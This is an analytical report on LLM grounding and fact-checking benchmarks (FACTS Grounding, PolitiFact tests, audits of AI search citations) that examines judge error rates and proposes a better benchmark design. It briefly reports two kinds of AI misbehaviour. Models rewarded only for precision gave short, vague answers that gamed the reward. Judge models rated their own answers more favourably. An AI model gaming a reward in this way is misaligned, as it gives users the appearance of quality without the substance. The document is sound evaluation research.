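If each claim has a 99% chance of being grounded, an answer with 10 claims is fully grounded 90% of the time, and one with 30 claims is fully grounded 74% of the time.

The request check exists to stop models from exploiting this. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" contains nothing unsupported but gives no reasons.

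The risk is real when developers train models to be factual. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding a model only for the share of its claims that were correct led to much shorter, less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well wasn't enough. When they asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward therefore has three parts:

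reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

F is the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights given to detail and relevance.

FACTS Grounding gives no extra credit for detail, and its check that an answer meets the user's request is lenient. Jacovi and colleagues tested the 2024 judges on 450 answers with human labels. The published error rates are easiest to interpret if 150 of these answers failed to meet the request. In that case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 62.7% of the failing answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro 74.0% and GPT-4o 80.7%. An answer is disqualified only if all three judges reject it, so at least 80.7% of the failing answers would have passed the check.

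The leniency was partly deliberate, because Jacovi and colleagues wanted to remove only the worst answers and keep the benchmark focused on grounding. In the 2024 results, the check lowered models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points, which moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

### What the prompts leave out

The instructions to annotators ruled out prompts that needed mathematical or logical reasoning, expert knowledge or creativity, as well as questions about a text's tone or its author's intentions. The researchers then checked the prompts by hand and removed any that broke these rules.

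Google DeepMind explains that such prompts might require advanced reasoning in addition to grounding, which is a good reason to exclude them. If a user asked for a total and the model added the figures wrongly, the answer would fail even though the model had invented nothing. A low score could then reflect either poor arithmetic or fabrication.

But because FACTS Grounding deliberately excludes items that require calculation or multi-step reasoning, a high score can't show that a model does either correctly. Researchers can argue about how many items in LLM-AggreFact need these skills.

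Google DeepMind also says that a model must "synthesize the complex information in the document". Some requests, such as one for a summary of three kinds of complications, involve gathering material from several places. But a single passage can support each sentence of that summary, so the model doesn't have to infer anything from the passages together.

The judges' instructions discourage inference too. In the 2024 version, the instructions that worked best for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o allowed them to accept a sentence only if they found "straightforward, indisputable evidence excerpts". The judges could combine several excerpts but use outside knowledge only if it was "truly trivial". A strict judge might therefore reject the correct statement that three films last 558 minutes in total.

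### How often the judges are right

*The FACTS Leaderboard* tested possible judges for the 2025 version on 320 answers that people had labelled. It reports percentages, but these are enough to recover the counts. They fit whole numbers if 252 of the answers were grounded and 68 were not. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the calculation is:

- **Grounded answers passed:** 83.33% of 252 = 210
- **All correct verdicts:** 75.94% of 320 = 243
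- **Ungrounded answers caught:** 243 − 210 = 33

The reported precision confirms the result. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 210 grounded answers and 35 ungrounded ones, so its precision is 210 / 245, or 85.71%, which matches the published figure. The same calculation also reproduces GPT-5's published precision.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded answers caught | 33 of 68 (49%) | 46 of 68 (68%) |
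| Grounded answers wrongly failed | 42 of 252 (17%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |
| Accuracy | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65.9% | 70.1% |

A judge that passed every answer would be 78.8% accurate on this sample, more accurate than either of the chosen judges, so the researchers chose judges by macro F1 instead.

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of the ungrounded answers and GPT-5 about a third. A lack of mathematical skill probably doesn't explain many of these misses, since the benchmark's prompts avoid mathematics. A long answer contains many claims, and both judge models and people can overlook the one that has no support. Seo and colleagues found labelling errors even in datasets of single claims, so some of the 69 answers labelled grounded that GPT-5 rejected may have contained an unsupported claim.

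A judge's strictness also depends heavily on its instructions. With the older prompt, GPT-5 caught 19 of the 68 ungrounded answers and wrongly failed 18 of the grounded ones. With the newer prompt, which the paper calls "slightly modified", it caught 46 ungrounded answers and wrongly failed 69 grounded ones.

These error rates are probably a little too low, because the researchers used the same 320 answers to choose the judges and to report their performance. With 13 combinations of model and prompt to choose from, the best results will partly reflect luck.

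### What several judges can and can't fix

The benchmark uses more than one judge because language models tend to favour their own writing. Jacovi and colleagues found in the 2024 results that models scored their own answers 3.23% higher on average than other models' answers.

This bias didn't determine the ranking. Before disqualifications, GPT-4o ranked its own answers fifth of nine on the public prompts, behind three Gemini models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and third on the private ones, behind two Gemini models. The judges differed more in overall strictness. On the public prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave its own answers 90.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave them 83.6% and GPT-4o gave them 76.0%.

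In the 2025 version, one judge comes from Google and the other from OpenAI. If each judge favours its own company's models, the effect would partly cancel out between those two companies, but it would put models from Anthropic and xAI at a disadvantage.

Averaging the judges' scores reduces the effect of one judge's bias, but it doesn't remove their mistakes. If one judge wrongly fails 17% of grounded answers and the other 27%, a model that writes only grounded answers still loses about 22 points.

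### How judge errors compress the scale

Let *g* be the share of a model's answers that are really grounded. On the sample of 320, the 2025 judges passed an average of 78.0% of grounded answers and 41.9% of ungrounded ones. If the same rates applied to every model, and no answers failed the request check, then

expected score = 78.0*g* + 41.9(1 − *g*) = 41.9 + 36.1*g*

| Answers really grounded | Expected score |
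|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0 |
| 90% | 74.4 |
| 50% | 59.9 |
| 0% | 41.9 |

A model whose answers were all fully supported would score 78, and one with an unsupported claim in every answer would score 42. A real difference of 10 points between two models would therefore shrink to 3.6 points. Published scores have 95% confidence intervals of about 2 points either way, so the benchmark could easily miss such a difference.

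The scores may also be closer to the ceiling than they look. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 led Kaggle's FACTS Grounding leaderboard on 25 March 2026 with 76.17%. If the formula held for GPT-5.2, about 95% of its answers would already be grounded, and it could gain only about 2 more points rather than the almost 24 between its score and 100%.

### Why the error rates don't transfer

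The formula can't hold for every model, because OpenAI's o3 (36.2) and o4-mini (29.3) scored below its minimum. Chance could explain part of this, since the sample had only 68 ungrounded answers, which leaves each judge's catch rate uncertain by 11 or 12 points either way. The request check also lowers scores, though by less than 3 points in 2024.

A more likely explanation is that some ungrounded answers are easier to catch than others. Suppose every ungrounded answer in the sample had exactly one unsupported claim, and judges catch each unsupported claim independently. An answer with three unsupported claims would then get past Gemini 2.5 Flash 14% of the time and past GPT-5 3% of the time. A model that always wrote such answers would score about 9, far below 42.

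Length affects the top of the scale in a similar way. If judges are twice as likely to raise a false alarm somewhere in an answer that is twice as long, or roughly so, then a perfect writer who doubled the length of every answer would pass both checks less often. Treating each answer as two independent halves gives

½ × (0.833² + 0.726²) ≈ 61%

A wordy writer who made no errors would score about 61 instead of 78. The benchmark may therefore favor short answers for two reasons, because they have fewer chances to contain an error and give the judge fewer chances to wrongly flag a correct claim.

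There is also direct evidence that judges' error rates vary between samples. Researchers tested the three 2024 judges on an earlier set of about 400 answers and again on the 320 used for the 2025 version.

| Judge | Ungrounded caught, earlier sample | Ungrounded caught, later sample | Grounded wrongly failed, earlier sample | Grounded wrongly failed, later sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 27.9% | 11.3% | 21.4% |
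| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.5% | 14.7% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 29.4% | 17.2% | 11.5% |

All three judges caught less than 30% of the ungrounded answers in the later sample, about half their earlier rates or less. At the earlier rates, a writer whose answers were all grounded would score 89, and one whose answers were all ungrounded would score 45. The later rates would raise the second score to 76 and leave the first at 89.

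The later answers may have contained subtler errors. The prompts may also have differed, because the 2024 version used different prompts for different judges, while the later test is described as using a single older prompt. The researchers had also picked the best of seven prompts for each judge on the earlier sample, which made the error rates on that sample look better. Whatever the cause, one set of error rates can't be used to correct the whole leaderboard.

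### Scores before and after the change of judges

In December 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental led the benchmark with 83.6%. A year later, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, a lower score because the judges had changed. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, lists earlier Kaggle scores for five models that the new judges also scored.

| Model | 2024 judges | 2025 judges | Change |
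|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 | 74.2 | −13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3 | 69.9 | −15.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.1 | 56.1 | −23.0 |
| o3 | 69.9 | 36.2 | −33.7 |
| o4-mini | 62.1 | 29.3 | −32.8 |

The settings may not match exactly, since the earlier scores for o3 and o4-mini come from their high-effort mode. But the five models stay in the same order, which suggests that both sets of judges measure a real property of the answers. The gap between first and last grows from 25.7 points to 44.9 because the weaker models lost more, as one would expect if the new judges detect more unsupported claims. If the new judges had only become more likely to fail good answers, the best models should have lost the most.

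A score from the 2024 version therefore can't be compared with one from the 2025 version. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the earlier leader when the same judges graded both, so the drop from 83.6% to 74.2% doesn't show that models became less faithful.

Within the 2025 version, a more capable model can also score lower on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0 on grounding, 5.2 points below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but beat it by 13.2 points on questions answered from memory and by 19.9 on questions that required web search. One possible reason is that a model that has memorized more facts has more to leave out when it must use only the document.

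### Whether reasoning models write less grounded text

OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, had the two lowest scores in the 2024 FACTS Grounding results, at 62.0 and 61.7, while GPT-4o scored 78.8. The request check took only about half a point off each o1 model's score, so the low scores came from the grounding verdicts. In 2025, o3 and o4-mini scored below GPT-4.1's 45.6.

Other reasoning models did much better. GPT-5 scored 69.6 under the new judges, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 82.4 under the old ones, more than Claude 4 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, led the 2025 results.

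Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. Vectara, a company that tracks hallucinations in summaries, reports in *deepseek r1 hallucinates more than deepseek v3* that DeepSeek R1 had a hallucination rate of 14.3%, much higher than V3's. Vectara's leaderboard depends on an automated detector, which has limits. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes the company's attempt to improve on that detector with FaithJudge, a judge model given examples of hallucinations that people have marked.

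Chen and colleagues found that R1's hallucination rate was 10 points higher than V3's on average across six sets of open questions. QwQ-32B's was 13 points higher than that of Qwen-2.5-32B, a comparable model without long reasoning. The researchers suspect the cause is training that rewards success in mathematics and coding but neglects factuality. Their own reasoning model, trained with the three-part reward, had an average hallucination rate 23.1 points lower than its starting model's and gave 23% more correct facts, so reasoning evidently doesn't have to make a model less factual.

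Those questions came without a document, so the results concern what models remember. The same is true of much of the research in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which cites several studies where reasoning models hallucinated more. A model that invents facts when its memory fails may still follow a text it is given.

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, did supply documents, and their results favour reasoning models. They compared o1, o3 and GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 on eight summarization datasets, including news, dialogue and chapters of novels. They tested GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt and with eight prompts that made it reason in different ways, for example by planning first or revising a draft. GPT-5's summaries scored highest for faithfulness on automated measures, and o1 and o3 also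 did better than GPT-4.1 with the reasoning prompts. But letting a reasoning model reason at greater length didn't reliably help and sometimes made its summaries less consistent with the source.

This seems to conflict with the poor FACTS Grounding scores of o1 and o3, but the two tests score errors differently. The summaries were mostly short, and the automated measures scored them on a scale. FACTS Grounding asks for long answers and fails them for a single unsupported claim. A model that is usually faithful but adds one unsupported detail to many of its answers could do well on the first test and badly on the second. The automated measures may also overstate faithfulness, since Yuan and Zhang found that a judge model tended to rate summaries as more faithful than people did.

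Models can also be much better at checking text than at keeping their own writing grounded. In Bai and colleagues' comparison of verifiers, o3 and GPT-4.1 both averaged 84.8 and GPT-5 averaged 85.9. On FACTS Grounding, the same three models scored 36.2, 45.6 and 69.6. The scores aren't directly comparable because the measures differ, but the models were within about one point of each other as verifiers and more than 33 points apart as writers. A reader could have learned very little about which of the three was the best verifier from how well each wrote from a document.

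## Whether scores predict performance on real claims

According to Rao and Callison-Burch, verifiers with near-human benchmark scores keep failing in deployment on claims that require several steps of reasoning, a calculation or evidence from several sentences. They cite no study of a deployed system. Their own evidence, which is the boiling-point example and the near-random scores on claims made from school word problems, doesn't come from real use. Verifiers may well fail this way in deployment, but other evidence is needed to show it.

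### Rating political claims

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims that PolitiFact had already checked. The models had to match PolitiFact's rating, choosing from six that range from "true" to "pants on fire" (false and ridiculous), or answer that they lacked enough information. In one condition, a model saw only the claim and who made it. In the other, it also received the three, six or nine summaries most similar to the claim from a database of 24,451 PolitiFact articles.

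The table gives macro F1 for some of the models on the main set of 6,137 claims.

| Model | Claim only | Claim and six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

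Without reasoning or search, the models scored between 0.14 and 0.32 from memory. Picking one of the six ratings at random would score about 0.16 on this mix of claims, so the weakest models did no better than guessing. Having six ratings to choose from makes the task hard. In an earlier study that DeVerna and colleagues cite, GPT-3 was nearly 70% accurate on PolitiFact claims when it only had to label them true or false.

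The summaries raised macro F1 by 233% on average, while reasoning raised it by only 0.06 points when models worked from memory. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is access to the right information, not reasoning over it. If so, finding evidence is the main difficulty, and a model that can only match a passage to a claim is already very useful. The errors models still make when given good evidence would then show how much the other skills matter.

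### The verdict inside the evidence

The study can't establish this, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. For 98% of claims, the claim's own summary was among the top six, so a model could usually succeed by finding it and copying the verdict.

Including the verdicts probably matters a great deal. In Shukla and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 70B's score fell by nearly half when the verdicts were removed from PolitiFact's articles. That test used five ratings and longer texts, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but much of the 233% gain might disappear if DeVerna and colleagues repeated their test without the verdicts. The verdicts could also explain why DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one when both had the summaries.

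The remaining errors are also weak evidence about synthesis. Given six summaries, GPT-4o rated 86% of claims correctly, but its precision was about 97%, so it was nearly always right when it chose a rating. Most of its errors were therefore probably cases where it gave no rating, citing insufficient information, even though the matching summary was almost always there. The best system, GPT-4o with web search and summaries, was wrong on about 8% of claims. Roughly three-fifths of those errors were on "pants on fire" claims, and the published figures imply that it rated most of these "false" instead.

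Llama 3.2 3B had the same summaries as the other models but scored only 0.38, compared with 0.64 for the 11-billion-parameter version and 0.84 for the 90-billion one. Picking the relevant text out of six short summaries and using it is evidently a skill that small general-purpose models can lack.

Models were also bad at recognizing when the summaries didn't help. DeVerna and colleagues counted the evidence as insufficient whenever the claim's own article was missing from the results, but models often gave a rating anyway. Some of those ratings may have been reasonable, since politicians repeat themselves and another article could have covered the same statement.

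Web search failed in a different way. GPT-4o improved greatly with search, but 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article that contained the rating. Gemini 2.0 Flash almost never cited a page and scored slightly lower with search (0.27) than without it (0.32). The same search-enabled model reached 0.87 when given the summaries, so its low score came from what it retrieved or failed to retrieve, not from an inability to read a fact-check. Usmanova and colleagues found a similar gap between retrieved and hand-picked evidence with Claude Opus 4.8.

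### How often citations fail

In audits of AI search, auditors take sentences that a deployed system has written, open the cited pages, and judge whether they support the sentences. Grounding benchmarks test the same judgement, but the audit results mostly measure how well the system writes, and only indirectly how well a verifier would check its work.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) examined the summaries that Google places above its search results. They split 7,491 of these into 98,020 single-fact claims and had Grok 4.1 Fast compare each claim with the cited pages. Grok classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported.

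The rate for video sources is similar, but it varies with the judge and the subject. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) checked 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had attributed to YouTube videos. Three judge models, working from the transcripts, titles and descriptions, found between 3.7% and 18.7% of claims unsupported. Some of the missing support was on screen. When one judge could also watch the videos, it found support for about a quarter of the unsupported claims in a test sample.

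Research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports, seem to do much worse. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified*. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the usual problem was a relevant page that didn't support the sentence citing it. At least 94% of their links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the facts only 39% to 77% of the time.

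Part of the difference between these audits comes from whether they count single claims or whole answers. In Google's overviews, 89% of the claims had support, but only 41.9% of the overviews were free of unsupported claims. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports a separate analysis by the company Oumi, which found that the linked pages didn't fully support 56% of the correct answers. An 11% failure rate for single claims and a 56% failure rate for whole answers can result from much the same behaviour.

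Onweller and colleagues also treat a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, so some sentences will be checked against sources that were never meant to support them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another evaluation, which put citation accuracy at 78% to 94% on DeepResearch Bench, a set of research tasks that Onweller and colleagues also drew on. The two evaluations used different models and methods.

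The 11.0% figure for Google could be too high or too low. Xu and colleagues didn't collect pages from social media. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. But when people rechecked 100 of Grok's verdicts, they found two errors, both claims that Grok had wrongly marked "supported". Grok had given that verdict 40 times in the sample, so 5% of its "supported" verdicts were wrong. If the same were true of all its "supported" verdicts, the true rate would be about 15%.

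In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), a study by 22 public broadcasters, journalists rated all 2,709 answers to news questions. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. Gemini had such problems in 72% of its answers, and each of the other three assistants in no more than 24%. These figures include answers with no sources, so they aren't rates of unsupported citations. Some of the other errors also suggest problems with search. The question about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake was among those that most often led to significant problems, and an assistant that reads an old article correctly will still give an outdated toll.

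### Missing, overstated or wrongly combined

Missing support is the most common failure in Google's overviews. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with each other about 1.4%. One overview said that Artemis II orbits the Moon, an error that a verifier can catch from one passage, because a cited page said that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

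In the video audit, the most common type of failure depended on the judge. GPT-5.2 classed 60% to 66% of the failures it found as overstated, meaning the claim exaggerated what the video said. The other two judges mostly found claims with specific details that the video didn't contain.

None of these audits has a category for a wrong combination or a wrong calculation. A wrong total would count as contradicted or missing, so the audits can't show how common such errors are. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, has a category closer to these errors. Its annotators label a number "wrong source" if it appears in the evidence only for a different experiment, metric or dataset.

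Indirect evidence suggests that combining sources leads to mistakes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. They compared what each agent wrote with the material it had received, so failures of web search didn't count against it. In two of the systems, the agents that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% and 14.9% of sentences. In the third, Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences.

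The systems used different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap. Many of the mistakes were accurate statements with lost or incomplete citations. Only about 31% of the errors that AI-Q's main agent introduced into final reports were statements that its material didn't support. The exact rates are uncertain because the judge model, GPT-5 mini, agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

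Onweller and colleagues found a similar pattern when they raised the limit on agents' tool calls from 2 to 150. The share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The cited pages stayed on topic throughout. The agents may have struggled to keep many sources apart, but a report based on more searching may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

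These results suggest that the skills missing from benchmarks matter for writing research reports. But finding evidence and judging entailment are enough to check most claims in short answers. In Google's overviews, 84.6% of all claims had direct, explicit support, and only 4.4% had support that was looser or had to be inferred. About 95% of the supported claims therefore needed only direct extraction, at least after Xu and colleagues had split them into single facts.

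### From a benchmark score to accuracy in use

No published study appears to correlate verifiers' benchmark scores with their accuracy on the output of deployed systems. The human check of Grok's verdicts comes closest to measuring accuracy in use. Grok was 95.6% accurate when weighted by how often each verdict occurred. But a correlation requires data on many verifiers, and this check covers only one, with no benchmark score reported alongside its accuracy.

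Even a verifier whose accuracy carried over perfectly could disappoint in practice, because unsupported claims are rarer in use than in most benchmarks. Let π be the share of claims that are unsupported, *r* the share of those that the verifier catches, and *f* the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. The share of its warnings that are correct is then

π*r* / [π*r* + (1 − π)*f*]

Take a verifier that catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 90%.

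| Claims that are unsupported | Warnings that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 11% | 53% |
| 4% | 27% |

Scores on a balanced sample can fail to predict how differently two judges will behave on the full dataset, as the video audit shows. On 101 claims labelled by one annotator, about half of them supported, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human labels 95.0% of the time and GPT-5.2 94.1%. On the full dataset, GPT-5.2 flagged two to three times as many claims as Gemini 3 Flash.

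A proper test of whether scores predict performance on real claims would start with a random sample of claims from deployed systems and save the cited pages as they were when the systems cited them. Xu and colleagues collected pages later, and only 48% of claims in their climate category appeared to be supported, largely because weather pages had changed by then.

At least two people would have to label each claim without seeing any verifier's verdict, and then resolve their disagreements, because a single person's labels aren't reliable enough. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), human judges and GPT-4o disagreed mainly about partial support, and an independent person who reviewed the disputes agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge.

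The sample of claims would have to be large. If 11% of claims are unsupported, 1,000 claims include about 110 unsupported ones, and if a verifier catches 80% of those, the estimate of its catch rate has a margin of error of about 7 or 8 percentage points. With 10 verifiers, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.36 for 30 verifiers. Researchers would also need to measure the verifiers' general ability separately, because it could explain the correlation.

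Finally, annotators would have to mark which claims can't be verified without combining passages or calculating. If Rao and Callison-Burch are right, benchmark scores will track accuracy on these claims much less closely than on the others.

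## How a benchmark could measure the sub-skills separately

Rao and Callison-Burch make five recommendations for building better benchmarks. Each would remove one reason a high score is hard to interpret but leave others in place.

| Recommendation | What it would rule out | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Look for items where word overlap misleads | Success by matching words | Whether the verifier can do more than judge one passage |
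| Add claims that need several sentences | A high score without combining evidence | Whether errors come from missing a sentence or from failing to connect it |
| Add numerical items | A high score without calculating | Whether errors come from the wrong figures, the wrong operation or bad arithmetic |
| Report results by domain | A good average that hides a weak subject | Why the subject is weak, since domains also differ in document length and labelling rules |
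| Add a "partial support" label | Equal credit for noticing a missing detail and a contradiction | Where partial support begins and ends |

VitaminC already rules out simple word matching, but a single passage settles each of its claims. HoVer's claims need several passages, but a wrong verdict doesn't show whether the verifier overlooked a passage or failed to connect it with the others.

Numerical claims raise the same problem. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that models fall short on real claims that require several steps and a calculation. Generating several lines of reasoning for the claims that seemed complex improved results by 18.8% over a single attempt, but the gain could have come from better reading, a better choice of figures or better arithmetic. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), a public competition, has a track for numerical and temporal claims that reports a score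 for each verdict, which shows which verdicts a system gets wrong but not which skill failed.

Finer labels help only if their boundaries are clear. *LLMpedia* (2026) instructs its judge to separate "refuted" from "insufficient", but "insufficient" covers both partly supported claims and claims that the evidence never mentions. The researchers needed an explicit rule and three worked examples to stop the judge from labeling claims "refuted" just because the evidence didn't mention them.

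Naming the type of error is also harder than detecting one. On the summaries that Bai and colleagues built, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell from 90.0% to 60.5% when it had to choose among six types of error and "no error" rather than only detect errors. It recognized 3.3% of the errors that reversed a cause or a sequence of events. Unfamiliar categories may explain some of this drop, because two small verifiers trained on the same scheme scored 91% and 92%.

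Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each component of a composite ability separately and running baselines on the subtasks. For grounding benchmarks, this means pairing each harder condition with an easier one that differs in only one respect.

### A crossed design

A benchmark could separate finding evidence from combining it by varying the two independently. Its makers would write two kinds of claims about the same documents: claims that one passage settles and claims that need two. Each verifier would then judge every claim twice, once with only the needed sentences and once with the full document. The results for one verifier might look like this invented example:

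| | Needed sentences only | Full document | Cost of finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-passage claims | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Two-passage claims | 72% | 66% | 6 points |
| Cost of combining | 18 points | 22 points | |

Having to find the evidence costs 2 points on one-passage claims and 6 on two-passage claims. Having to combine evidence costs 18 points even when the verifier has exactly the sentences it needs. The interaction is the extra cost of facing both difficulties at once:

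(72 − 66) − (90 − 88) = 4 points

This verifier mainly needs to get better at combining. Perfect search would raise its accuracy on two-passage claims only from 66% to 72%.

Only part of the 18 points reflects the difficulty of combining passages, because a verifier that reads two passages also has two chances to misread something. If it misreads one passage in ten, it will misread at least one of two passages 19% of the time, so its accuracy would fall to about 81% even if it always connected them correctly. That leaves 9 of the 18 points for combining. A benchmark could measure the effect of the extra passage directly with a third group of claims that need two passages but no inference from them together, such as "George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732."

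The size of the interaction also depends on whether increases in error are measured in percentage points or in relative terms. With the full document, the error rate rises from 10% to 12% on one-passage claims and from 28% to 34% on two-passage claims. The increases are 2 and 6 percentage points, but each is about a fifth of the starting rate, so there is almost no interaction in relative terms. The benchmark's makers should choose the scale before they see the results.

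A claim-only run shows how much of each score comes from the evidence at all. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, combines such a run with the other conditions in a ratio:

share of the advantage recovered = (full document − no evidence) / (needed evidence − no evidence)

If the invented verifier scored 55% on both kinds of claims without any evidence, it would recover 33/35, or 94%, of the possible advantage on one-passage claims, but only 11/17, or 65%, on two-passage claims. The ratio is meaningless when the needed evidence doesn't help. For this reason, Xia had to exclude 9 or 10 of 38 question groups for each model in a test with questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

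Running the design on many verifiers would also test Rao and Callison-Burch's conclusion. The results would show whether LLM-AggreFact scores correlate more strongly with accuracy on one-passage claims than with accuracy on two-passage claims.

### How many claims the design needs

With 400 claims in a cell and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 points

The standard error of a difference between two independent cells is 2.8 points, so an 18-point drop from combining the sub-skills would stand out clearly. But the interaction depends on four cells, and if all four were independent, its standard error would be 4 points, as large as the interaction in the example.

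Testing the same claims with and without the full document makes the estimate more precise, because only the verdicts that change affect it. Suppose the full document turns 10% of the verdicts on two-passage claims from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. For one-passage claims, suppose the figures are 5% and 3%. The standard error of the interaction then falls to about 2.3 points, but the benchmark would still need roughly 1,100 claims of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point interaction. If several claims share a document, their errors may be related, and the benchmark would then need more claims.

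### Tests that already separate some of the steps

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, came close to the crossed design, although the task was to answer questions rather than check claims. Six leading models answered 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents. The models received either only the documents that contained the answer or the whole set. Each question was labeled with the number of linked facts it required. The table averages the published results over the six models.

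| Linked facts | Questions | Needed documents only | Whole folder | Cost of finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 100% | 97% | 3 points |
| 3 | 9 | 93% | 80% | 13 points |
| 4 | 17 | 84% | 70% | 14 points |
| 5 | 7 | 66% | 57% | 9 points |

Accuracy fell by about a third between two and five linked facts even when the models had only the needed documents, so failed search can't explain most of the decline. But only seven questions required five facts, so a single faulty question could shift the five-fact accuracy by up to 14 points. Sánchez later found two faulty questions in the set. Without them, the number of models with a statistically clear drop in accuracy with the larger folder fell from four to two.

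The test's design assigns each question a number of linked facts, but as Sánchez acknowledges, nobody has shown that every question needs that many steps.

Other tests vary how hard the evidence is to find. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a nine-billion-parameter model 293 claims to check, first with small collections of evidence that annotators had chosen, and then with the full collections. The model's accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, depending on the dataset. The full collections held up to about 20 million passages, so we can infer little from this drop about how well a model finds a passage inside one supplied document.

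The results with the small collections are more relevant to grounding benchmarks. The system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims, though the model had all the evidence it needed for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model declined to decide. In the other 18, it gave a verdict, but the program's automatic checks overruled it. For one claim about Labor Day, the model's reasoning correctly led to "refuted", but it entered "supported" as its verdict, and the program changed that to "not enough information". A benchmark should therefore save the model's original verdict as well as the final one, or it may count a formatting error as a failure to reason.

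*DocScope* (2026) separates more steps for long documents with page images. It gives models the right pages, then adds descriptions of the right regions of those pages, and finally adds the facts in those regions. The main obstacle was extracting facts from the page. A test with only "needed sentences" and "full document" conditions would not distinguish failures at this step from failures of reasoning.

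In *M³-VQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images and Wikipedia, the best model answered only 58.7% of questions correctly even when given the exact sentences it needed. Giving models those sentences instead of the whole sections containing them raised accuracy by 4.8 points.

Document length also affects how hard it is to find evidence. In Xia's synthetic test, Qwen2.5-14B recovered 99.9% of the possible advantage when the input had 4,000 tokens, but 30.1% when it had 16,000. If two-passage claims came from longer documents than one-passage claims, their lower scores could be due to length, so both kinds should use the same documents.

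### Making sure that a claim needs both passages

A two-passage claim belongs in the test only if neither passage is enough alone. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives an example that is easy to turn into such a claim: "The director of *Parasite* was born in 1969." Supporting this claim requires both the passage naming Bong Joon-ho as the film's director and the passage giving his year of birth.

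Each claim that needs two passages to support it can produce three test items, one with both passages and two with one passage missing. MiniCheck used a similar method of deleting sentences to create training data. If a benchmark gives credit only when a verifier gets all three items right, random guessing succeeds one time in eight instead of one time in two. Using invented people and films would keep a verifier from relying on facts it remembers.

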